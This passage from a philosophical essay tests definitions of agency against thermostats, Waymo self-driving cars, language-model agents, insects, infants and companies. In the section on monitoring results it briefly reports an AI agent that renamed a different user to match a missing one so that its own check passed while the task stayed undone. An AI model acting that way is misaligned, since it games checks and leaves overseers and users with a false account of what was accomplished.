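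It is less clear whether the car meets Kenton and colleagues' test. If its software already contains instructions for wet roads, one could say that the car has a single, unchanging policy for both wet and dry weather. It would then resemble the frozen policies that they generally exclude. But if driving in the rain counts as a different policy from driving in the dry, the car adapts. Miehling and colleagues avoid the problem by accepting contextual adaptation, which requires only a change in behaviour, not in the underlying software.

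### The cut between "none" and "some"

Miehling and colleagues write that functional agency is "not a binary notion" but lies on a spectrum, and in the same paragraph they say that it excludes devices such as thermostats. Both can be true because a system can meet each of the three conditions to a greater or lesser degree, but a system that doesn't meet one of them at all has no functional agency.

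However, a simple system can easily meet both requirements. Suppose a thermostat has to bring a house to 20 degrees by seven in the morning, and it stores an estimate that the heating raises the temperature by two degrees an hour. If the house is at 16 degrees, it starts at five. One winter the heater weakens, and by seven the house has reached only 18. The thermostat revises its estimate to one degree an hour and starts at three the next morning.

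This thermostat has an outcome model, though the model is a single number. It adapts when that number changes, and the adaptation improves its performance, so it meets all three conditions. Because it updates its own rule from experience, its adaptation is parametric, which Miehling and colleagues rank above the car's contextual adaptation. Few people would expect a thermostat to rank above a self-driving car on any condition.

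An even simpler device could pass the experiment with the cooler. Some buildings send hot water through their pipes in winter and chilled water through the same pipes in summer. A thermostat with a sensor on the pipe could reverse its rule when the water turned cold, as a system pursuing the target would. It needs only one extra switch, whose position represents whether opening the valve will warm or cool the room. To exclude this device, the three conditions would have to specify how detailed an outcome model must be or how many kinds of change a system must be able to handle, and they specify neither.

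The learning thermostat might fail the experiment with the cooler, because its designers didn't allow for the possibility that heating could lower the temperature. That alone shouldn't disqualify it, since all adaptive systems, including people, adapt only within limits.

### When a condition is ad hoc

Requiring agents to have wheels would also exclude the thermostat and count the car as an agent. A condition is ad hoc if the only reason for including it is that it gives the verdict someone already wanted. An ad hoc condition can't support that verdict, because anyone who thinks thermostats are agents will reject the condition. The wheels condition is also unlikely to help with new cases, since having wheels has nothing to do with acting.

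The best reason for requiring adaptation is that it separates systems that pursue a result from those that happen to produce it. Kenton and colleagues hold that only a system that would adapt if circumstances were different can be trying to influence something in a systematic way. They argue for this with the example of the rock in the pipe, which almost everyone agrees is not an agent. They treat the thermostat as a borderline case and then apply the definition to it. Their argument for the condition therefore doesn't depend on already believing that thermostats are or aren't agents.

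The condition also affects what we can predict. Someone who believes that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees will predict its behaviour correctly only until the heater changes. If a system adapts, its goal remains a useful guide to its behaviour in at least some new circumstances. Kenton and colleagues care about this because they work on AI safety and worry that artificial agents may pursue their goals in harmful ways in situations their designers didn't anticipate. A system that can find new means to its goal poses a different problem from one that repeats the same action.

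Requiring an outcome model needs less separate defence if adaptation already depends on having one. The main result of *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) suggests that it does. The proof assumes access to the best decision under any mixture of conditions, and derives facts about causes and effects from the points where that decision changes.

Suppose the mouse can also choose a sure reward that it values as much as a 60% chance of getting the cheese. On the original ice, going right is better than the sure reward only if the cheese is more than 70% likely to be on the right. Someone who sees the mouse switch at 70% can calculate that it chooses as if it will reach the side it heads for 75% of the time. Its behaviour therefore contains the same information about the ice that an outcome model would. This argument is strongest for systems that cope well with a wide range of changes.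 The thermostat with the extra switch copes with only one, so its behaviour reveals very little knowledge of causes.

These reasons show that adaptation marks a real difference between systems, but not that it is what makes something an agent. Franklin and Graesser could accept all of them and still classify the thermostat as an agent that doesn't adapt. Requiring adaptation is easier to justify for a particular purpose, such as finding systems that will keep pursuing a goal when their circumstances change, than as an account of what everyone means by "agent".

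### Who sets the car's goal?

A self-driving car doesn't decide that it wants to go to the supermarket. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, points out that a traveller sets the destination, while designers and lawmakers set the goals for safety and obeying traffic rules. He still thinks that the car is an agent. He distinguishes several forms of agency, four of which matter most for the car:

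1. **Basic agency** is pursuing goals on the basis of representations of the environment. Nyholm takes his example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who imagines a robot that moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
2. **Principled agency** is pursuing goals within rules that forbid some ways of reaching them.
3. **Supervised and deferential agency** is principled agency under an authority that can stop the agent or take over.
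4. **Responsible agency** includes the ability to understand criticism of one's actions and to defend or change them in response.

Nyholm attributes the first three kinds of agency to self-driving cars, but only within the domain of traffic. The car uses its sensors and an internal model of its surroundings to reach a destination, follows traffic rules, and is supervised by people who can intervene. He denies that it has responsible agency because it can't discuss the reasons for what it does.

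Nyholm compares the car to a small child, who can also pursue goals and follow rules under supervision but probably can't yet debate the merits of an action. A child who decides to play with toys while a parent watches is acting individually. If the parent tells the child to rake leaves and checks that the work goes well, Nyholm calls this collaborative agency, even if the child does most of the raking. He places the car in the same category because it serves goals that people set.

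Supervision and borrowed goals therefore affect what kind of agent the car is and who is responsible for what it does, but they don't stop it from being an agent. This seems right for the child, since a child who rakes leaves because they were told to is still acting. Calling the car "collaborative" is more doubtful, because people who collaborate usually understand that they are doing something together, and the car may not represent its passenger as a partner. One could instead call it an agent that people use as a tool.

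Nyholm's account also depends on what the supervisors do. He contrasts a person in the car who can take over the driving with engineers who monitor how the cars perform and update their systems. In a driverless taxi, the passenger chooses a destination and the company supervises the car. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, also has staff who can help remotely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes changes that allow more "Remote Assistance" if a car enters a construction zone on a freeway.

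Whether a car generates its own actions depends on what kind of remote help it gets. If a worker tells the car that a lane is closed and the car plans a new route, the car still generates the action. If the worker steers the car, the actions come from the worker, and the car meets the condition of action generation only if the system's boundary includes the worker. A car might therefore meet this condition for most of a journey and fail it for the few minutes when a worker is steering.

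### Slowing down for a flood

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads.

Driving into deep water can cause a car to lose control, so a flood changes what steering and braking achieve. This is the kind of change that matters for functional agency. The car responded in roughly the right direction but not by enough, so it adapted badly. A car that could not adapt would have kept the same speed no matter what it detected.

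This is harder to classify because the definition requires adaptation to maintain or improve performance. If it had to do so every time, no human driver would qualify either, since people also drive into floods. Miehling and colleagues require that a system be capable of adapting, and one failure doesn't show that it lacks that capacity. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, repeats Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Such a record would be hard to achieve without adjusting to many changes in traffic and road conditions.

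We can separate bad adaptation from an inability to adapt by asking whether any information would have led the system to do better. If the car would have taken another route had its map marked the road as closed, then it could adapt, but in the actual case it misjudged what it detected. No information would help an ordinary thermostat connected to a cooler, because it cannot register that the cooler cools. Kenton and colleagues use a similar idea when they count people as agents on the ground that people would usually adapt if suitably informed.

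Waymo's other failures in 2026 had more varied causes. In April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones without recognizing them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo attributes the May incidents to the cars failing to recognize the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A car that doesn't recognize a construction zone lacks the information it needs to adapt, while one that recognizes the zone but gives priority to another hazard has that information and weighs it badly.

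Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes another case, a collision in which a car followed a police officer's traffic directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. If the car stopped obeying because it could no longer see the officer, it was behaving reactively in this respect, although Miehling and colleagues class self-driving cars as stateful. A system can evidently track some parts of its situation and not others.

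Between June 16 and June 29, Waymo updated its cars' software to recognize construction zones better and give them more priority. Engineers diagnosed the problem and changed the rule, so whether the update counts as the cars adapting to experience, and specifically as parametric adaptation, depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If we include the engineers' work, we should also include the work of a thermostat's designers, and both systems pass. If we include only the device, the thermostat fails, and the car passes only if its software can adapt between updates.

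The larger system of the cars and the company can also adapt badly. Between October 1 and November 9, Waymo's cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes, according to Rivers. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California barred the cars from its freeways from November 11. Waymo suspended freeway rides elsewhere while it worked on another remedy. Keeping the cars off freeways prevents the mistake but doesn't give them any new ability to adapt to a closed lane.

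## Language models: which condition they fail, and whether they still fail it

Whether a self-driving car generates its own actions can depend on where the system's boundary lies. The boundary matters even more for language models, because people use names like "ChatGPT" both for a program that only writes text and for one that also does other things.

A language model continues a piece of text. In an example from *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), ChatGPT continues "Elephants don't play" with "chess". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 175 billion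 parameters, which are numbers set during training and fixed while the model is in use.

A bare language model does only this. It keeps no memory of a conversation. The conversation can continue only because the software around the model feeds the earlier messages back in each time. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

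A language-model agent joins such a model to tools, memory and a loop. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues call the extra part a "harness", the code that writes the prompts, reads the answers, runs the tools and keeps track of the task. If a program has a bug, a bare model can suggest a correction, while an agent can open the file, change it, run the program, read the error message and try again without anyone typing a new prompt. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* notes that the original ChatGPT could not perform actions itself, but AI agents now answer emails, pay bills and schedule meetings.

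A verdict that is right about a bare language model may be wrong about an agent that uses it, even if the parameters are identical. Many verdicts in the literature are about ChatGPT as a chatbot, so they may not apply to ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in 2025.

### Two failures and part of a third

Barandiaran and Almendros judge ChatGPT by strict readings of the three conditions from 2009: individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. ChatGPT fails individuality because it doesn't produce or maintain itself. People keep it running, and what it does has no lasting effect on it. It's also unclear whether the individual would be the text the model is processing, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing.

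ChatGPT fails the normativity condition because nothing is good or bad for it the way sugar is good and poison is bad for a bacterium. Engineers chose the measure of error that guided its training. Barandiaran and Almendros call its output "purpose-structured" because ChatGPT learned from texts that people wrote for a purpose, but they deny that ChatGPT has a purpose of its own. As evidence, they point out that language models can often identify their mistakes when asked but never notice them otherwise.

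That evidence is now dated. They acknowledge elsewhere in the work that newer "reasoning" models have planning and self-evaluation built in, so a model can correct an earlier step before it finishes its answer. This doesn't affect their main argument, which is about whether anything is at stake for the system. A system can detect mistakes without having anything at stake, as a spell checker does.

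ChatGPT fails the asymmetry condition only partially. A prompt triggers it, and it has no internal state to draw on, but each token it produces becomes part of the text it processes next, so it helps shape what it responds to. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to something that rolls downhill while reshaping the landscape. They accept that memory, planning and tools increase this asymmetry, but still deny that language-model agents are genuine agents, because the other two conditions remain unmet.

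Whether a well-built agent passes therefore depends heavily on how the conditions are combined. If it meets the asymmetry condition, it passes a test that requires only one of the three, but it fails the conjunctive test however many tools it is given. There is also a tension with the 2009 account, which treats individuality as a precondition for the other two conditions, so a system without individuality shouldn't be able to have even some asymmetry.

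Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that the verdict depends on a theory of mind. Some philosophers hold that thinking consists of drawing inferences from representations of the world, as when someone reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella. A language model can make the same inference and tell someone to take an umbrella, so on this view it is hard to rule out that ChatGPT is an agent.

### One list, two verdicts

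Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, start from Floridi and Sanders's three conditions: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. They conclude that current AI systems lack even the basic agency they attribute to bacteria. Floridi reached the opposite conclusion in a 2023 article about ChatGPT. He wrote that we have "decoupled the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent" (quoted in van Lier, 2023, *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*), and he calls the result agency without intelligence.

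Formosa and colleagues cite Floridi's article in support of their position. The article supports the claim that language models don't understand what they write, but not the claim that these models aren't agents, since Floridi counts them as agents.

A language model can count as an agent or not under the same three conditions, because each condition can be read loosely or strictly. The table applies both readings to a bare model in a chat window.

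| Condition | A reading on which it passes | A reading on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | It receives text and returns text | It must perceive its surroundings directly, through a body |
| Autonomy | It keeps writing after the prompt without further input | It must pursue objectives that it has set itself |
| Adaptability | An instruction changes how it answers later questions | Experience must change the model itself |

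The loose reading of autonomy is close to Floridi's own use of the word. He counts a pendulum as autonomous, and a model halfway through a long answer similarly carries on by itself. The loose reading of adaptability depends on the level of abstraction. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) gives the example of a model that has never learned to multiply, but is told to add A to itself B times whenever a question asks for A times B. From then on, it can answer such questions. A user who sees only the questions and answers would say that the model's rule has changed, while someone who counts the instruction as part of the input would say that the rule is the same.

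The strict readings come from Formosa and colleagues, who object that AI systems don't learn from experience in real time and that they pursue objectives somebody programmed. The objection about learning follows from the adaptability condition. The objection about programmed objectives adds a new condition, because Floridi and Sanders did not require an agent to define its own objectives. A bacterium didn't choose survival as its goal either. One could reply that survival is the bacterium's own goal because its existence is at stake, but that reply relies on the normativity condition of Barandiaran and colleagues, so the disagreement is over a condition that isn't among the three.

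One of Van Lier's two objections to Floridi is that a language model doesn't produce meaningful text by itself. A person has to write a suitable prompt and judge whether the answer is correct, so the act belongs to a collaboration that includes an intelligent human. This describes the chatbots of 2023 fairly well, but it applies less to an agent that checks its own work by running a program. Needing a prompt is also a weak reason for denying that something acts, because a pharmacist who fills prescriptions only when customers bring them is still acting.

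The other objection is that Floridi's notion of an agent is broad enough to include earthquakes. That is true of the definition he and Sanders started from, but they added their three conditions to exclude earthquakes. Van Lier proposes a narrower notion, on which some things must be up to an agent, and leaves open whether language models satisfy it. One of the unanswered questions is whether a model can decline to respond at all.

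### Choice as randomness

Language models pass a conjunctive test in Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*. Let S be the information that a system has when it acts, A its action, and S′ what happens next. H measures uncertainty in bits, so a fair coin toss has an H of 1, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The three conditions are:

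- **Choice:** $H(A\mid S)>0$. The available information doesn't fully determine the action.
- **Effect:** $I(A;S'\mid S)>0$. Knowing the action helps to predict what happens next.
- **Predictive asymmetry:** $\Delta H=H(S'\mid S,A)-H(S,A\mid S')\neq 0$. Predicting what happens next is harder, or easier, than working out from it what came before.

Hafez and colleagues tested language models by having a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, play a student in conversations of 85 to 200 turns with Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini as the teacher. S was the conversation so far, A was the student's reply, and S′ was the teacher's next message. The asymmetry was negative in all 34 combinations of test, teacher and settings, which totaled 4,574 turns. The asymmetry was close to zero in simulations of a double pendulum, which takes no actions, and −0.56 for a program that controlled a simulated running animal.

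The asymmetry condition adds less than it seems to. By the standard rules for entropy,

$$\Delta H=H(S')-H(S,A)=H(S')-H(S)-H(A\mid S)$$

If a system runs steadily, so that its situation is as varied after an action as before, the first two terms cancel and ΔH equals −H(A | S). Any such system that meets the choice condition therefore meets the asymmetry condition too. In the conversations, S and S′ are different kinds of thing, and a long conversation can contain much more variety than a single message. That could make ΔH negative even if the student had no choice. Hafez and colleagues call the asymmetry "diagnostic", which suggests they regard it more as a sign of agency than as a part of it.

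Whether a language model counts as an agent then depends mostly on the choice condition, which it meets because it picks tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same model with the same parameters would stop being an agent.

The condition also gives a strange result for thermostats. A reliable thermostat fails it because what it senses and the state of its switch determine what it does. If a worn switch does the opposite of what it should one time in ten, H(A | S) is about 0.47 bits. The switch still affects the temperature, and in steady running ΔH is about −0.47, so the faulty thermostat passes all three conditions. Randomness of this kind is not what van Lier means by something being up to an agent.

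Hafez and colleagues conclude that current AI has agency but not intelligence, which resembles Floridi's verdict, though they define the terms differently. They require an intelligent system to monitor how well its interactions are going and to change what it can observe and do. They find that language models fail both requirements, because no model calculates how well its interactions are going, and because designers and users determine each model's vocabulary and settings. Formosa and colleagues find many of the same limits in AI systems, but treat them as a reason to deny the systems agency.

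### Are there only correlations?

Miehling and colleagues rate a language model well above a thermostat in functional agency. But they give its outcome model the lowest grade because, in their view, it captures only correlations between prompts and responses.

This is a fair description of how a model learns, since training rewards it for predicting which tokens follow which, but it doesn't settle what the model has learned. Someone predicting the next move in a written record of a chess game will do better by working out where the pieces are, and training might lead a model to do something similar.

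Van Duijn and colleagues review evidence that it can, including experiments by Li and others in 2023 with a model that predicts moves in a board game from a list of earlier moves. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that detects a particular fact from a model's internal activity, and used it to recover the state of the board. A probe may find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also edited the internal record of the board, and the model then predicted different moves. To track the board from moves alone, a model has to represent how each move changes it, which is knowledge of the effects of actions, though only in one game.

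In a 2022 experiment, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of words like "left" and "north" in a grid written out as text. GPT-3 could then apply direction words that the examples had not included. It could still do this when the researchers rotated the whole grid, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. There is no obvious reason why a model that had learned only which words go together would handle the rotation better than the scrambling.

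Other results favour Miehling and colleagues. GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely, but only 13% of the time when it was unlikely, although the procedure was the same. A system that only followed the procedure would not show this difference. According to van Duijn and colleagues, reasoning models do much better, but their accuracy still depends on how probable the answer is. Overall, the evidence suggests that bare models represent some effects of actions in some domains, and elsewhere fall back on what usually comes next.

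An agent can also intervene, which no amount of reading allows. A model that has only a house's heating records could conclude that heating makes rooms cold, but an agent with access to the switch can turn the heating on and see what happens. Miehling and colleagues suggest that when agents run code and perform experiments, causal reasoning could emerge in the whole system even if the language model inside it lacks it.

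Van Duijn and colleagues point out that this feedback mostly reaches the model as text and changes its parameters only if developers use it in further training. An agent that deletes a file and then sees an error might save the note "the program needs this file". The note relates an action to its outcome, and the agent can use it to choose what to do next, so it seems to count as an outcome model by Miehling and colleagues' definition, even though it is stored outside the language model. It is less clear how well agents represent outcomes in general. Van Duijn and colleagues find little evidence about this so far, and nearly all of it concerns agents' behaviour rather than what goes on inside them while they work.

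### Pursuing a goal over many steps

Success at a long task doesn't show how strongly a system pursues its goal, because a very capable system may succeed with little effort. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates ability from goal pursuit by measuring how far a model uses its abilities toward the goal it has been given. The tasks require gathering information, thinking and carrying out a plan, and the researchers use subtasks to find out what each model can do. For example, a model that can take accurate measurements might take many before giving an estimate, or stop after one.

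Suppose two models' results on the subtasks show that one could score 90 on the whole task and the other only 50. The stronger model scores 60, and the weaker one scores 50. The weaker model counts as more goal-directed because it makes fuller use of its abilities, but a test for agency based only on results would rank the stronger one higher.

Results can also mislead about what the goal is. If an agent fetches a key and opens a door, its goal might be the key or whatever is behind the door. If someone unlocks the door beforehand and the agent still fetches the key, the key looks less like a means to an end. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses changes of this general kind. After standard tests of ability, it alters the environment in controlled ways and sets tasks with several goals, some of them implicit or useful only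 as steps toward others. It also uses probes to examine the agent's internal representations.

Considering a system's architecture as well as its behaviour answers the earlier worry that a good enough imitation would pass any test of behaviour. *Interrogating artificial agency*, which uses ChatGPT as an example, argues that judging whether a system is an agent requires considering both. Architecture alone would also be a poor guide, since "it only predicts the next token" is equally true of a model that has learned to track the state of a game board and one that hasn't.

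Long tasks also test whether a system notices its mistakes. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that errors accumulate when nobody is there to correct them, and imagine an agent that follows a recipe with 98% accuracy and puts eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step succeeds with probability 0.98, independently of the others, an agent completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 13% of the time. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it finishes with none left unrepaired about 82% of the time. An agent that regularly completes such tasks is therefore either extremely accurate at each step or good at correcting itself. Self-correction in pursuit of a result is much of what the adaptation condition requires.

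### A thermostat with a goal and a model without one

Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, suggests that AI researchers could learn from how agency evolved in animals. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Goal-Directed Agency*, he argues that a thermostat has a simple form of goal-directed agency that current AI systems lack. The thermostat acts to bring the room closer to a target temperature, while a language model only responds to a stimulus, however sophisticated the response. Miehling and colleagues reach nearly the opposite ranking, excluding the thermostat and attributing some functional agency to the language model.

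Both rankings are reasonable given what they measure. Miehling and colleagues look for a representation of what actions do, which the thermostat lacks. Tomasello looks for a loop that compares results with a goal, and a bare model has no such loop with the world outside its text. Tomasello and others had already used the thermostat example in an earlier paper. In a commentary on that paper, Perner and Doherty agree that a thermostat can recognize when its goal is met, but they distinguish a system that can be described as having a goal from one whose behaviour is directed by an explicit representation of that goal.

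A language-model agent has the loop. If someone tells it to make a program pass its tests, it runs the tests, compares the results with the target of every test passing, changes the code and repeats the process until it reaches that target. A thermostat does the same with room temperature. Orange Pill Wiki's *Goal-Directed Agency* reports that Tomasello allows for such a loop in AI systems that can perceive and act, including in virtual environments.

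The agent arguably meets Tomasello's standard better than the thermostat does. In a summary of *The Evolution of Agency*, Tomasello describes psychological agents as feedback control systems that pursue goals, make informed decisions about how best to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor whether their behaviour is working. A simple thermostat doesn't choose among ways of warming a room, whereas the agent can search the web, read the documentation or write a test program, and which it does depends on what it has found so far.

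Language models are less dependable at monitoring their results. Miehling and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated workplace that couldn't find a particular user, so it renamed another user to match. The result then passed the agent's own check, but the task was not done. A thermostat fails in a similar way when somebody holds a candle under it and the heating goes off in a cold room, though here the agent caused the false reading itself. The agent was still steering toward something, even if it wasn't what the person wanted, so the case counts against its reliability more than against its having a goal.

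### What a harness can supply

Engineers can add ordinary software to meet many of the conditions that a bare model fails. The table shows the usual situation in late 2026.

| Condition | Bare model | Language-model agent | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a lasting state | No | Yes | Stored logs, facts and notes |
| Affects more than its own text | Only through a reader | Yes | Tools |
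| Carries on without a new prompt | Until its answer ends | Yes, once somebody starts it | A loop |
| Compares results with a goal | Only within its answer | Yes, not always reliably | Results that the tools return |
| Changes its own rule through experience | No | Sometimes | Saved notes, or further training |
| Has norms that nobody gave it | No | Not obviously | |
| Maintains itself | No | Not obviously | |

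Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil predicted much of this. Their test requires that a system's actions depend on its own history, its environment, and a repertoire of actions that it can extend, and that the system form new goals along the way. In 2024, they concluded that no language-model agent yet passed the test in the real world, but that two existing systems together had the missing parts.

One was a simulated village built by Park and others, in which each character stored what happened to it, looked up relevant memories before acting and made a plan every morning. When the researchers prompted one character to hold a Valentine's party, she invited nine others, three of whom invited more people. The guests changed their plans for the day accordingly. The other system was Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to search the web, read documentation, run code and carry out real chemical reactions with laboratory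 equipment. It lost its memory after each experiment and couldn't add to its four tools.

Combining the two no longer requires anything unusual. The harnesses that van Duijn and colleagues describe manage an agent's memory, tools and skills, and some use reinforcement learning to adapt its behaviour based on the results of its actions. An agent that can write code can also write itself new tools. The history and repertoire conditions therefore no longer justify excluding language-model agents as a class, though they still exclude particular ones.

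It is harder to judge whether language models form new goals. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil give the example of a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone and then tries to crack open everything it finds. Language-model agents set themselves subgoals all the time, and Miehling and colleagues note that when agents pass subtasks to one another, the original instruction constrains each later subgoal less. But an agent usually drops a subgoal when the task is over, whereas the monkey stays interested in cracking things open after it has eaten. An agent with lasting memory could keep a subgoal for longer.

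Acting without a new prompt is the easiest condition to meet and the least informative. An agent that a timer starts every morning meets it, just as a timer makes a thermostat autonomous in Floridi's sense.

The conditions of having its own norms and maintaining itself are different, because more tools and memory don't obviously bring a system closer to meeting them. A language model's parameters stay unchanged in a file when nobody is using them, while a bacterium that stops working falls apart. An engineer could make an agent's existence precarious by requiring it to earn money for its own computing and deleting it when the money ran out. Some things would then be good or bad for its survival. Barandiaran and Almendros could object that someone imposed this danger through a billing arrangement, and that the agent still wouldn't produce its own parts.

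Barandiaran and Almendros's own account, which doesn't require metabolism, suggests a better candidate. They hold that a network of habits can also form an individual, if acting on the habits keeps them going and gives the system standards of its own. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil explain that a character in Park's village that has often done musical things may record the reflection "I like music". The reflection makes further musical activities more likely, and those produce more memories of the same kind. This looks like the beginning of a habit that sustains itself, and no person wrote that sentence into the character's memory.

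It may still be too little. A person's habits depend on one another and on a body, while a character in the village would carry on just as well without the note about music. Researchers could test how far this is true of an agent that has run for months by deleting some of its notes and seeing whether it stops behaving coherently, carries on as before, or rewrites the missing notes.

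## When the conditions are so strict that real agents fail

Language-model agents seem to fail any test that requires an agent to maintain itself and to have norms that nobody gave it. This may be because they aren't agents or because the test is too strict. We can check whether a condition is too strict by applying it to cases that people had views about long before language models existed, such as insects, infants, paralysed people and companies.

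### Beliefs and desires that cause behaviour in the right way

The strict condition that philosophers have worked on most comes from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard theory of action, which grew out of Donald Davidson's work in the 1960s. On this theory, people act intentionally when their beliefs and desires cause what they do in the right way and also make sense of it from their point of view. Suppose a woman flips a switch because she wants to read and believes the switch will turn on a light. Her desire and belief cause her finger to move, and they also explain why moving it made sense to her. An agent is then anything whose mental states can cause behaviour in this way.

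The light may also alert a burglar she knows nothing about. Alerting him is still something she does, because the same event is intentional under another description, turning on the light. If she had alerted him with an involuntary sneeze, the event would not be intentional under any description, so it would not be an action.

The words "in the right way" exclude certain accidents. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement they would justify, but he didn't let go intentionally. In another well-known example, a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him accidentally kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle.

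Philosophers have not agreed on what the right way is, and Davidson despaired of spelling it out. So anyone who uses the theory as a test relies on a condition that is easier to recognize in examples than to state.

The theory can seem too strict even for healthy adults. A jazz musician doesn't appear to form a belief and a desire about each improvised note. Defenders reply that the theory doesn't require conscious deliberation, and that the musician's general intention to play guides movements learned through practice. This is a good reply for musicians, who have plans and intentions, but it doesn't help with organisms that may have neither.

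### Reflecting on one's reasons

Acting for a reason can also mean something more demanding. In *Fellow Creatures* (2004), Korsgaard develops an idea from Kant about what distinguishes rational animals. A cat sees a mouse as something to chase, and chases it. A rational animal is also aware of wanting to chase the mouse, so it can ask whether it should. In *The Activity of Reason* (2009), she defines a reason as a ground for someone's belief or action that the person has endorsed.

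Korsgaard thinks that other animals act too, so she doesn't require an agent to be able to ask whether it should do what it is inclined to do. The smell of a pie may make someone's mouth water and bring them to the kitchen, but only going to the kitchen is an action. She admits that this difference is hard to explain in an animal that can't reflect, but has no doubt that it exists. In her view, the ability to reflect separates rational agents from other agents, and probably people from other animals.

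### Insects, infants, locked-in people and companies

The table applies four strict conditions to four cases. Language is one of them because Davidson thought nothing could have beliefs without it. According to *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024), Davidson argued that to believe something is to take it to be true, which requires the concepts of truth and falsity, and that only those who exchange meanings with other speakers have these concepts.

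| Case | Beliefs and desires | Language | Reflection on reasons | Bodily movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging bee | Disputed | No | No sign of it | Yes |
| One-year-old crawling to a toy | Probably | Barely | Not yet | Yes |
| Person with complete locked-in syndrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes, if states that play the right role are enough | Through its members | Through its members | Through its members |

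Most adults pass a conjunctive test with all four conditions, but the bee, the infant and the locked-in person fail. The company passes only if its members' actions count as its own. A test that required any two of the four would be much easier for these cases to pass. But a bare language model might pass it too, since it uses language and can write a paragraph questioning its last answer, which may count as reflection.

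The bee clearly fails the language condition, but there is a reasonable case that it has beliefs and desires. Carruthers argues in *Invertebrate Minds* that navigating insects and spiders have a psychology of beliefs, desires and planning that is basically similar to ours. Bees can learn a long sequence of actions that is rewarded only at the end. *Phenomenal interface theory* describes how they connect long flights and particular ways of handling flowers with the nectar they eventually get.

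Bees also respond differently to the same stimulus depending on their internal state. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* reports that bees reacted more cautiously to ambiguous stimuli after a simulated predator attack, and more positively after an unexpected reward. A sceptic can still explain much of this by drives, simpler mechanisms that push an animal toward food or away from danger without representing either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, drives sometimes explain behaviour just as well as desires do.

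A one-year-old who crawls around a chair to reach a toy can barely talk and can't yet consider whether the toy is worth the trouble. Korsgaard nevertheless counts infants as rational beings whose reason has not yet developed. She classifies them by the kind of being they are rather than by what they can do now. That may be reasonable for infants, because we know how they normally develop. It would be hard to do the same with an unfamiliar system, because the test is supposed to tell us what kind of thing it is.

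Locked-in syndrome, usually caused by damage to the brainstem, leaves people awake and able to think but almost completely paralysed. Most can still blink or move their eyes up and down. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French journalist with the syndrome, dictated a book by blinking when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the letter he wanted. His blinks meet the standard theory's conditions as well as any action does, because he wanted to write a certain word and believed that blinking would produce it.

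In the rarer complete form, people can't move even their eyes. They fail every test that requires an agent to act on its environment, including Franklin and Graesser's, just as a thermostat does when its wires are cut. The standard theory can still count them as agents because it allows for mental actions. The philosopher Alfred Mele argues that deciding can be a mental action, since a person who is deciding usually intends to settle the question, even if they don't yet intend to settle it in a particular way. A completely paralysed person who decides to go over a memory or compose a letter is acting in this sense.

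A different difficulty with companies is whether they have mental states at all. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, points out that economists routinely explain what a firm does by attributing goals and choices to it, and argues that well-organized groups can meet the functional conditions for having beliefs and desires. A board can also ask whether the company's policy is justified and change it, which is closer to reflection than anything a bee does. But one could say that only the directors believe, want and reflect.

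A group's decisions are not always just those of its members. Suppose three directors have to decide whether to build a plant, and the company's rule is to build if the plant is both safe and affordable.

| | Safe? | Affordable? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

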